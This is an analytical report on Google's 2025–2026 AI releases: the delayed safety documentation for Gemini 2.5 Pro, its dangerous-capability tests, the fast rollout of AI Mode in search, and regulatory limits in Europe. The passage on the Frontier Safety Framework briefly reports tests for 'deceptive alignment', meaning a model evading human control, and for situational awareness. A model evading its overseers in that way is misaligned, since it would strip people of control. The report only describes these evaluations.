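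| Date in 2025 | What Google released | Days since public access began |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, "experimental" version | 0 |
| 16 April | Short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Longer card, with results of tests for severe dangers | 34 |
| 6 May | Updated preview of the model | 42 |
| 17 June | General availability, with the technical report the same month | 84 |

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after people could first use the model and two months before general availability. Most of the dispute that followed was about which of these dates should count as the release.

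### What Google had promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary promises that Google and several other companies made to the US government in July 2023. In the first, the companies agreed to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team each major new model. In the sixth, they agreed to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" that would include the safety evaluations conducted and the results of adversarial testing. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation replaced them, so the change of president in January 2025 did not end them.

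In May 2024 Google signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Paragraph VII requires them to be open with the public about those assessments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks.

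Neither text exempts experimental releases. The White House commitments apply to "public releases", and a model that hundreds of millions of people can use for free is hard to describe as anything else. However, the commitments cover only models that are more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but its own comparison was more mixed. The model scored 84.0% on a test of graduate-level science, ahead of every rival's single-attempt score, but trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a software-engineering test by 63.8% to 70.3%. Google could have argued that the model was not the most powerful overall, but that would have contradicted its advertising.

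The Seoul text has a lower bar, since it covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Its weak point is that it does not define "deploying". If a model counts as deployed only when its developer declares it finished, then Google had until June. But that declaration does not change who can use the model or what it can do, and the risk of misuse depends on both.

| Commitment | Does it cover the March release? | What Google did |
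|---|---|---|
| White House 1: internal and external red-teaming | Yes, if the model was beyond the industry frontier | Reported internal red-teaming before release; the outside tests it later described used the May version |
| White House 6: a public report on the model | Yes, on the same condition | Published a short card after 22 days; the text sets no deadline |
| Seoul I: assess risks before deployment | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of "deployment" | Ran internal tests before release, though perhaps not all those for severe dangers |
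| Seoul VII: public transparency about the assessments | Yes | Published little detail until 28 April |
| Seoul VIII: explain the part outsiders play | Yes, at any stage of release | Mentioned outside testers in April and named some of them in August |

The late report is therefore not a clear breach of the White House commitments, which set no deadline for reports. A same-day deadline might also push staff to rush their tests or the write-up. But the White House text also describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and a report that arrives three weeks after release cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime. The case against Google is stronger under paragraph VIII. Google could have explained in one sentence who had tested the model, but for months it did not answer reporters who asked.

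### The critics and Google's replies

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published on 9 April, was the first detailed criticism of the release. In it, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that companies that could not keep even their most basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. She thought the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry.

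Google published the card a week later, and Bankston called it "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told TechCrunch that the card contained so little information and came so late that nobody could verify whether Google was keeping its commitments.

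The card included some safety results, but they were hard to interpret. Google reported that the model broke its content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, when answering text with text. It did not give either model's rate, so the fall could have been from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. By 9 May Google had revised its tests, and the reported improvement for the same March model was 7.0 points. In the June report, after another revision, it was 0.9 points for a later version. Google fairly warned readers not to compare these figures, so outsiders could not follow the model's progress from one document to the next.

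In response to criticism, a Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave the fullest explanation in a TechCrunch interview published on 3 April. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the production version launched. She described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model. She also said Google was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry and was still working out how best to release them. After the model card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

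Doshi's remarks are good evidence that competition affected the pace of releases, because she was a senior manager speaking under her own name in the company's defense. But she was describing a race with other AI developers and did not mention a threat to search. Her description of the release as limited is less convincing, since Google had opened the model to all its free users days before the interview appeared.

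In August, 60 British lawmakers from several parties signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The number later rose to 63. They argued that a developer has deployed a frontier model "in every meaningful sense" when anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google DeepMind to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and independent groups that tested each model, with dates.

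The lawmakers overlooked some of what Google had published. They wrote that only a minimal model card had appeared a month after the release, but the card came after 22 days, and Google added many pages of results on 28 April. Their complaint about outside testers was accurate, since the April additions mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Google's reply that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI". AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Google then told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. Both statements can be true, but the institute's tests could not have informed Google's decision to release the model in March.

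### How Google tests for severe dangers

Critics most wanted to see the tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published policy on severe dangers. Google introduced it in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and "deceptive alignment", the danger that a model will evade human control. For each danger, Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings.

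The distance between the two lets Google test models at intervals. Let A be the alert threshold, C the critical level, and J the largest improvement Google expects before the next round of tests. The thresholds are safe if:

A + J < C

Suppose the critical level is 100, the alert threshold is 70, and models improve by at most 25 points between rounds. If a model scores 65, its successor should score no more than 90, so even before testing the successor, Google can be fairly confident that it is below the critical level. Google actually combines several tests with experts' judgement rather than using a single score, but the reasoning is the same. That reasoning fails if a new model improves by much more than expected.

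Google applied this reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 9 May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google's own policy therefore allowed it to release the new model before running the full set of tests on it.

As predicted, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it came closer than its predecessor to the one for help with cyberattacks, passing the alert threshold. A model reaches that critical level if it could cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a version released in the next few months might reach the critical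 level, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on protections.

In its June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google said a later version of the model solved 6 of 12 hard challenges, still below the critical level. Google's experts found some of the model's answers about biological, radiological and nuclear dangers precise enough to be potentially usable, but the model did not consistently get users past the hardest steps. It solved only 2 of 11 challenges that tested whether it understood its own situation well enough to act on it.

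These results suggest that releasing the model was not reckless, but the delay still mattered. For 34 days the public was using a model that could trigger one of Google's own warnings, and nobody outside the company could read about it. Google either knew and had not told the public, or had not finished the test.

### Unfinished, unpublished or waiting for a later stage

Bankston suggested two explanations for the sparse model card of 16 April: Google may not have finished its safety tests, or it may have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. A third possibility is that Google had finished the tests but was slow to write them up. The evidence points to different explanations for different tests.

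Google had probably run its routine safety tests but not published the results. These tests included automated tests during development and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's development team carry out with questions the developers have not seen. A Google DeepMind council used the assurance results when it decided on the release. Google named both kinds of test in its statement of 2 April, and no one has produced evidence that it skipped them.

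The evidence is mixed on whether Google completed its tests for severe dangers before releasing the model. Google's model card of 16 April listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among activities held "prior to release". But the spokesperson had not mentioned them on 2 April, when they would have been the best answer to the criticism. In the 9 May version, Google dropped the words "prior to release", moved the framework tests to their own section, and cited the older model to explain its confidence. The change may have been only editing, but it would also be a natural correction if some of the tests had finished after the release on 25 March.

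Google was still revising the results in May. It recalculated the model's score on a set of AI research tasks and replaced the deceptive alignment results with those from newer versions of the tests. Neither correction changed the finding that the model was below the critical levels. If Google had had complete results in March, it would have had little reason to publish a card without them in April, when the missing results were the main complaint against it. It seems more likely than not that Google had some of these results at launch and finished or checked the rest afterwards.

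Most of the outside testing that Google has described came later still. *Gemini 2.5* reports that independent groups had several weeks with the preview announced on 6 May. Google had released that preview "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could have it sooner (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). The groups chose their own methods and could turn off the model's safety filters. One asked experts to play attackers planning a mission and found the model's advice on chemical and biological weapons too general to enable an attack. Another found that the model was much better at cybersecurity tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The groups did not test the final version that Google made generally available in June.

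Doshi's explanation was that the card would come with the production launch. This was a real policy, but Google's actions did not match it. Google published the card and the results on severe dangers while the model was still a preview, so it could evidently publish before general availability. It had also made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available without publishing a model card. TechCrunch reported this gap and found that Google's most recent card was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model more than a year old. Google appears to have published some documents earlier than planned after the criticism, though it kept the full technical report for June, as it had said it would.

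If Google had finished its tests and only the paperwork was late, the episode shows that the company had become less open, not that it was taking more risk with the model itself. If Google released the model before finishing the tests for severe dangers, it accepted an untested risk at launch, relying on a prediction based on tests of an older model. That prediction was reasonable and turned out to be right, but Google itself found that the new model had improved markedly "across the board", and tests of an older model are least reliable after a large improvement.

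### What rivals published in the same months

OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. In April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but as Kahn and Nolan pointed out, OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the level that would have prevented its release. Without new tests, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

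Google was not unusually careless by the standards of the time. Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April, was about as short as Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by the end of August. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that his group had focused on Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

But OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report on 16 April, the day Google published its late and much shorter model card, and released GPT-5 with a safety report that summer. OpenAI was releasing models at least as quickly as Google, so competition alone cannot explain Google's three-week delay. Each company seems to have documented the models it considered most important and allowed itself exceptions for the rest. Google's exception was more surprising because it covered its best model.

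Competition could also affect the safety rules. That April, OpenAI revised its policy on severe dangers. According to Kahn and Nolan, it would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Google's framework tests compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with fixed levels of danger, and nothing in its published results suggests that it relaxed those levels because of a rival. The pressure shows in the timing of Google's publication and possibly of its testing.

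### Gemini 3, released with a model card

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3, on 18 November 2025 and put it into search the same day. This time it published a model card at launch, whereas the first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the public got access. In the announcement, Google said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside assessors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did not give TIME the same three names until August.

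This met part of what the lawmakers had asked for in August, although Google did not say it was responding to them. It also makes the delay in March harder to excuse as an unavoidable result of moving fast, because Google put Gemini 3 into its most important product faster than any earlier model and still published the documentation on time.

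## AI Mode, 2025: from test to general release in eleven weeks

Google put Gemini 3 into search through AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine that it had begun testing eight months earlier. Google had tested AI Overviews in Search Labs for about a year before showing them to everyone, but it announced AI Mode's release to all users in the United States after 76 days of testing. The shorter test could mean that Google had learned how to run such a product, or that it was now willing to find more of the faults after release.

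### How AI Mode answers a question

Where an AI Overview adds a short summary above the ordinary results, AI Mode gives a longer answer in place of them, and at first users had to choose it from a separate tab. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* describes its main technique as "query fan-out", which works roughly like this:

1. The model breaks the question into subtopics and plans a set of searches.
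2. It runs these searches at the same time, on the web and in Google's own databases of facts, places and products.
3. It adjusts the plan in light of what it finds.
4. It combines the results into one answer with links.
5. If the user asks a follow-up question, the model interprets it using the earlier conversation.

Google illustrated AI Mode with a question about how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat. A person using ordinary search might look up each device and compare the pages. AI Mode compares the devices for the user, who can then ask what happens to the heart rate during deep sleep. 9to5Google reported that in early tests, people's questions were twice as long as traditional searches, and they followed up about a quarter of the time.

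A longer answer has more places to go wrong. If an answer contains *n* separate claims and each has a chance *e* of being false, independently of the others, then:

chance that the whole answer is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer made of eight claims is entirely right only 85% of the time. Searching several sources may lower the error rate for each claim, so AI Mode is not necessarily less accurate than an overview. But a user who asks a follow-up may build on a mistake in the first answer.

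### Why AI Mode affects search revenue more directly

AI Mode replaces the search results page, whereas an AI Overview keeps the ordinary results, and the advertisements among them, further down the page. Reid, the head of search, told The Verge in May 2025 that "the search results page was a construct" (quoted in Platformer's *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill*). Reid argued that the page of links reflected how the web was built, and that AI models could now gather the information directly.

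Moving people off that page could be costly. Take an invented figure of $50 for 1,000 ordinary searches, or 5 cents each. If a fifth of them move to AI Mode and earn half as much there, the total falls to $45:

800 × 5 cents + 200 × 2.5 cents = $45

Google would then need about 11% more searches, in the same mix, to get back to $50. Google says its AI features do produce extra searches. According to *AI in Search* (Reid, 2025), AI Overviews increased use of Google by over 10% in its biggest markets in an internal experiment, for the types of search that show them. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that AI Mode was also adding searches, but gave no figure.

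The number of searches is an awkward measure here because Google promotes AI Mode as a way to ask in one question what might once have taken several searches. A question that replaces three ordinary searches removes three chances to show ads, though each follow-up question may create a new one.

### The dates behind the eleven weeks

Google launched the test on 5 March 2025 (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils Expanded AI Overviews and Experimental AI Mode*). It first invited Americans who subscribed to its $19.99-a-month AI plan, and they had to opt in through Search Labs. In April it began admitting free users from a waitlist, and on 1 May it dropped the waitlist, according to 9to5Google (2025).

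| Date in 2025 | Who could use AI Mode | Days since the test began |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Invited US subscribers who opted in | 0 |
| 1 May | Anyone in the US who joined through Search Labs | 57 |
| 20 May | All US users, by Google's announcement | 76 |
| Mid-June | US users generally, as the release actually began | About 100 |
| 21 August | Users in more than 180 further countries and territories, in English | 169 |
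| 7 October | Users in over 200 countries and territories, with more than 35 added languages | 216 |

Some accounts give 1 May as the date of the general release, but people still had to join Search Labs then. Reid wrote on 20 May that the release was starting and that a new tab would appear "over the coming weeks", but it took three weeks to begin, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expands AI Mode beyond English*. The interval from test to general release was therefore closer to fourteen weeks than eleven, still about a quarter of the time Google had given AI Overviews.

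Google started testing AI Mode in India on 24 June and removed the Labs requirement there within weeks. It launched AI Mode in the United Kingdom in late July without an opt-in, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Expands To The UK* (2025). The August expansion covered far more countries at once, but only in English. In October, Budaraju's *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (2025) announced an expansion to over 40 more countries and territories, many of them in Europe. AI Mode went from a test for paying Americans to a nearly worldwide product in seven months.

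### What made a shorter test possible

Google had much more experience by 2025. More than a billion people were using AI Overviews when the AI Mode test began, and Google had spent ten months dealing with the errors they reported. It was also giving AI Mode the protections against satire that it had added after the 2024 launch. Search Engine Journal reported that at a press preview in May, Reid acknowledged "edge cases" in which overviews had given wrong or even harmful information, and said Google had made corrections and improved the results through further training. Because AI Mode was built on the same ranking and safety systems as AI Overviews, it could be expected to need less testing.

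The people who tested AI Mode were not typical search users, however. In *A closer look inside AI Mode*, Google's account of its development, Marini (2025) says that people skilled in using AI, or "AI power users", guided the early work. The first people admitted through Labs were paying for an AI subscription, and later ones had sought out an experiment. Such people can give detailed feedback, and by May there were millions of them. But they probably know better than most that a fluent answer can be wrong, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would cope with a confident mistake.

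Google planned to test AI Mode on people less enthusiastic than those who had joined Labs. On 1 May, it said in *New ways to interact with information in AI Mode* that a small percentage of people in the United States would see the tab "in the coming weeks" without joining Labs. When it announced the general release on 20 May, it had at most 19 days of results from this test, though it could have kept learning from it until the tab spread in June.

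Google also changed the model at the last moment. The test in March used a custom version of Gemini 2.0, but Reid announced on 20 May that a custom version of Gemini 2.5 would be used in both AI Mode and AI Overviews in the United States from that week. Gemini 2.5 was generally more capable, so users may well have received better answers than the testers had. But the feedback from most of the eleven weeks was about a different model, and a new model can have new faults. Google may have made a similar change before it launched AI Overviews.

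The separate tab was a stronger safeguard. People who chose AI Mode knew they were asking an AI system, while people who saw the first AI Overviews had only searched Google. The tab also kept the number of users low at first, which limited the harm from any error. It remained a safeguard only as long as Google kept AI Mode separate from ordinary search.

The last safeguard was to show web results when the system had little confidence in its answer. Google said this was most likely for current events, where facts change quickly. AI Mode also used older search systems to detect signs of self-harm or searches for explicit content, and was designed to show links in those cases where appropriate. Yet Google wanted AI Mode to write an answer "as much as possible" and expected it to respond to far more questions than AI Overviews did. It described the fallback as a precaution for "this early testing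 phase" and said AI Mode would answer more questions as its confidence grew. Reid's announcement of the general release did not mention the fallback.

These measures made the March test careful. They do less to justify how quickly Google moved afterward, because it removed the opt-in and replaced the model at about the same time. A more cautious company could have released the new model to Labs users first and opened the tab to everyone a month or two later.

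Google evidently still distinguished between features by risk, even as it moved AI Mode itself out of Labs. In May it demonstrated AI Mode finding event tickets and filling in forms, with the user completing the purchase, and said the new features would go to Labs users first. A wrong answer about a ticket can cost somebody money, so it made sense to test these features separately.

### The faults Google disclosed

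Google published a list of AI Mode's known problems when the test began. AI Mode could, "in rare cases", state false information confidently, and it could misread a web page. It could appear to hold opinions or adopt a persona if a user prompted it to. When asked to compare two things, it might wrongly treat them as equivalent. It could lose track of a conversation after several follow-ups or carry context into a question meant to be separate. It also still made errors in mathematics.

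Google had already admitted one of these faults in 2023, when it said that its AI summaries could appear to confirm a false claim in a question. It warned that AI Mode might likewise give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" The problem is more serious in a conversation, where a user can keep asking leading questions and take each answer as further support for a mistaken belief.

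Google described one technical measure against false statements, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. Its researchers rewarded the model for statements that it had reason to consider accurate and that the retrieved material supported, and encouraged it to look up additional facts. This addresses two weaknesses of AI Overviews, false answers and answers that the linked pages do not support. Google gave no before-and-after results, so outsiders could not tell how much it helped.

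The company also said it had run "rigorous internal evaluations" and used trusted testers, who found AI Mode "incredibly helpful". It did not say how many testers it had, how many answers they checked or how often they found mistakes, so "rare" could mean one answer in 50 or one in 50,000. Google disclosed the types of error well by the standards of the Bard launch, but the public could not judge from this whether AI Mode was accurate enough for a general release. In her May post inviting everyone in the United States to use the product, Reid gave no test results and did not say which of the faults Google had fixed since March.

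In 2023, Google chose to keep its AI summaries dry, partly so that people would not trust them too readily. AI Mode also departed from that choice, because a system that takes follow-up questions invites that kind of trust. Google tried to limit the effect by training AI Mode to be neutral and avoid personas, but it now accepted the conversational format that had raised the concern.

### What outsiders found

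There is less independent evidence about the accuracy of AI Mode than of AI Overviews. Oumi's widely reported test covered only AI Overviews, as did the large studies of claims on trending topics and of health advice. Their error rates can't be assumed to apply to AI Mode, because it runs more searches and writes longer answers.

Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, described a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found that Google's AI search sent fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked it. This conflicts with Google's account of delighted testers, though both could be accurate if enthusiasts and ordinary users want different things. Pichai had told investors in July that AI features in search were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week. That could be true even if each search produced fewer clicks, since the total also depends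 on how many people search.

The study did not measure whether AI Mode's answers were correct. Fewer clicks still matter for safety, because Google relies on links to let users check the model's answers, and users who don't open the links don't get that protection.

### What executives said about speed

Reid had told staff in June 2024, after the errors in AI Overviews, that Google should not hold back features because of occasional problems. Pichai went further at a strategy meeting that December, telling employees that 2025 would be critical, the stakes were high and the company needed to move faster, according to CNBC. Google opened the test of AI Mode less than three months later.

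Pichai's call for speed is good evidence of what Google's leaders wanted, because he was speaking to the people who would do the work. It is weaker evidence about AI Mode, which Google had presumably been developing before he spoke. Employees' warnings about Bard and the image generator eventually became public, but no comparable warning about AI Mode has surfaced. Pressure for speed might have led Google to cut the test short, or a team that was already confident might have met a demanding schedule.

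By October 2025, Google was advertising its speed to investors. "Our momentum is strong, and we are shipping at speed," Pichai said on an earnings call, according to CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*. He had an obvious reason to say so, since investors had punished Google in 2023 for appearing slow. Marini's account of AI Mode presented both thorough testing and speed as strengths, describing "relentless testing" and a launch "just three months later".

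### Gemini 3 in search on its first day

When Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, it said this was the first time it had brought a Gemini model to search on day one. Gemini 2.5 had reached search eight weeks after the first public release of its Pro version in March. Goldman (2025) reported the same-day release in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, but the model reached few Google Search users. Google offered it to paying subscribers in the United States, who had to open AI Mode and select "Thinking" from a menu.

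On 26 November, Google began automatically sending the hardest questions in AI Mode to Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). Google had said this feature would also go to American subscribers. Restricting it to them limited the effect of any fault, but Google may have had other reasons. A more capable model usually costs more to run, and access to it gave people a reason to subscribe.

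Google broke more clearly with past practice when it released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model in the same family, and made it the default in AI Mode worldwide on the same day. With earlier models, Google could watch how people used them in its chatbot and developer tools before putting them into search. A same-day release leaves no time for this, so Google has to find the important faults in its own tests.

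Gemini 3 could also write code for an interactive tool while answering, such as a calculator for comparing two mortgages. Such a calculator is harder for a user to check than a sentence that links to its source, because it is made for one question and has no original to compare it with. If the model gets a formula wrong, the result may look more authoritative than a mistaken sentence would.

### From a separate tab to the main search page

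AI Mode had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. On 19 May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), Google announced that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users and that the number of questions had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Four quarterly doublings would multiply the number of questions by 16, so even if Google had halved the error rate over that year, users would have encountered about eight times as many errors.

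AI Mode became less separate from ordinary search as its audience grew. In June 2025 Google began testing an AI Mode button inside the search box on its homepage. That September Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted that AI Mode would become the default, then said two days later that he had not meant it was replacing the main search engine. In December Google started a worldwide test on phones that took people from an AI Overview straight into AI Mode. In May 2026 Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that this route was available to everyone on phones and computers, along with a redesigned search box.

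On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said that Google had brought AI Overviews and AI Mode together into "one seamless Search experience". Somebody who types a follow-up under an overview now enters AI Mode without first choosing a tab, and may not notice the change. In March 2025, Google had responded to the risk of errors by pointing out that users had to opt in and click to use AI Mode. Sixteen months later, the opt-in was gone and it was no longer clear to users that a click took them to a separate product. Rijo (2026) noted in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that Google also offered no setting to turn off either feature.

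In late October 2026, Google told investors that searches in AI Mode earned less than ordinary ones. Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Search revenue growth had slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed the disappointing growth to "lower monetization" in AI Mode (Landymore, 2026, *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*). One marketer had cut a client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500 in a year.

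Landymore also pointed out that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Search revenue was still growing, but its share fell partly because of growth in Google's cloud business. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. AI Mode seems to have brought Google more searches while reducing what it earned from some of them.

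The day after the shares fell, one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his browser, which prompted speculation that Google was retreating. He still had AI Mode in other sessions, and Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce the change. The same week, Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries.

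## Limits Google kept: Europe, elections and young users

Google expanded AI Mode rapidly but did not offer it in France until July 2026. It had also kept Bard out of the European Union until July 2023 and closed to teenagers until that November, and then stopped it from discussing elections. Google left many of those users and conversations to ChatGPT, which is the best evidence that it cared about more than speed and stayed more conservative than its main rival.

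Google made a similar case for itself. Doshi (2023), in *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*, told US senators that the company released generative AI in stages, starting with trusted testers. Before Bard's launch, hundreds of employees volunteered to try to make it break Google's rules. Google also consulted privacy regulators before expanding Bard to 40 languages. That expansion took Bard into the EU, a month later than Google had planned.

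| Limit | How long it lasted | Who imposed it | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Bard in the EU | 64 days after its near-worldwide release in May 2023 | Google, then the Irish regulator's questions | ChatGPT was available |
| No AI Overviews in the EU | 315 days after the US launch in eight countries, 799 in France | Google, citing EU and French law | ChatGPT was available; Meta delayed its assistant |
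| No AI Mode in France | 428 days after Google announced its US release | Google, citing French regulation | ChatGPT was available |
| Few election answers from Gemini | About a year at least, from early 2024 | Google | Microsoft had a similar limit; OpenAI's was narrower |
| Bard for adults only | About eight months | Google | OpenAI accepted users from 13 with a parent's permission |
| No chatbot for under-13s | About two years | Google, under children's privacy laws | OpenAI kept the same limit for longer |

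### Bard and the Irish regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to assess the risks before they use personal data in ways that could seriously affect people's rights. Google has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission supervises it. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), Google told the regulator in late May 2023 that it would release Bard in the EU by mid-June, which left about three weeks at most for questions. The regulator had concerns about the extent of Google's assessments and found information missing from the documents. Google delayed the release to act on the regulator's first recommendations.

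Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, told The Irish Times (2023) that his office had sent detailed questions and "Google paused the launch". Neither account mentions a formal order, so Google made the decision itself, though under obvious pressure. Bard opened in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks late. Google had added a more prominent warning, clearer privacy notices and explanations of the technology, and let users opt out of human review of their conversations. It promised the regulator a report after three months. Most of these changes protected privacy, and only the warning did much to address false answers.

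The four-week delay is evidence that Google was constrained, because it had considered Bard ready for Europe in May. Google itself chose the earlier wait, leaving the EU out of both the March launch and the May expansion. Bard reached Brazil on the same day as the EU, and Fortune (2023) noted that Brazil's data protection law follows the European model. Google seems to have decided when to launch in each country partly by legal risk.

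The United Kingdom does not fit that pattern well. It kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet Google opened Bard there on the first day. On 15 June, 86 days later, the British regulator, the ICO (2023), asked Google for copies of any data protection assessments for Bard and PaLM 2, the model then behind it. It also asked whether Google had assessed how likely children were to use Bard, and warned that it could compel an answer. Google may already have done these assessments, but the regulator apparently did not have them while the public was using Bard, so Google did not itself treat a regulator's review as necessary for a safe launch.

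In September 2024, the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google had carried out the required assessment before deploying PaLM 2. Fortune (2024) considered this a fairly minor step because the model was already outdated and it was unclear what Google might have to stop doing.

TRPlane's *Google delays its AI chatbot in the EU after regulator concerns* noted that OpenAI had not held ChatGPT back from Europe. Europeans could therefore use it 225 days before Bard. OpenAI dealt with regulators after the launch. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so it had no single lead regulator to consult. Google was more careful than OpenAI here, but it also had an established regulator that would expect to hear from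 it.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode in Europe

AI Overviews reached the EU ten months after the United States. In *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*, Budaraju (2025) announced their arrival in Germany, Italy, Spain, five other EU countries and Switzerland on 25 March 2025. Only signed-in adults could see them.

*Google’s AI feature on hold in most EU member states* (Kroet, 2025) quotes an unnamed senior Google executive who blamed the wait on three EU laws, saying they "hold back the launch of innovative features". The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the dangers their services pose to the public, and the Digital Markets Act stops powerful platforms from favouring their own services.

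All three laws apply across the EU, so they cannot explain why Google launched in eight countries and held back in the other 19. Language explains only part of the difference, because Google launched the feature in Belgium in English alone and could have done the same in the Netherlands. Google also still faced legal risk when it launched. PPC Land reported that the launch came a week after the European Commission's preliminary finding that Google's search results might be breaking the Digital Markets Act. Google may have needed the ten months for legal work, but it was also campaigning against these rules and had a reason to blame them for the delay.

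Meta made the same complaint when it finally launched its AI assistant in Europe that month. Civil society groups told Kroet (2025) that European consumers were not missing out and that companies had to be held accountable. They had a point about AI Overviews, because the delay, whatever Google's reason for it, kept most Europeans from seeing the advice about glue and rocks.

*Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Negreiro, 2025), reports that the summaries were available in every EU country except France by October 2025. AI Mode arrived in Germany, Spain, Italy and several other EU countries that month. In a post quoted by Thurrott (2025), Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, blamed "regulatory uncertainty in France" for the absence of both features there.

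This explanation is more convincing, because France had a specific rule and a record of enforcing it against Google. Under "neighbouring rights", a branch of copyright, press publishers can demand payment when a platform reuses their articles. In 2022 Google made commitments to the French competition authority about how it would negotiate those payments. In March 2024 the authority fined Google €250 million for breaking those commitments, partly because it had trained Bard on publishers' articles without telling the publishers. A feature that summarises news articles could lead to another fine.

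Google launched both features in France on 22 July 2026 (Lellouche, *Google AI Overviews*, 2026). Less than three weeks later Apig, an association of French newspapers, asked the competition authority to make Google honour the 2022 commitments (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). The publishers wanted the same remedy the authority had imposed on Meta in July, a return to negotiations and a plan for payment (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026). Google had evidently judged the risk correctly, and it launched without settling with the publishers.

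The French delay was the longest of these limits, but it reveals little about how many false answers Google would accept, because the dispute was over who pays for journalism. Even an accurate summary could infringe a publisher's rights.

### Election questions

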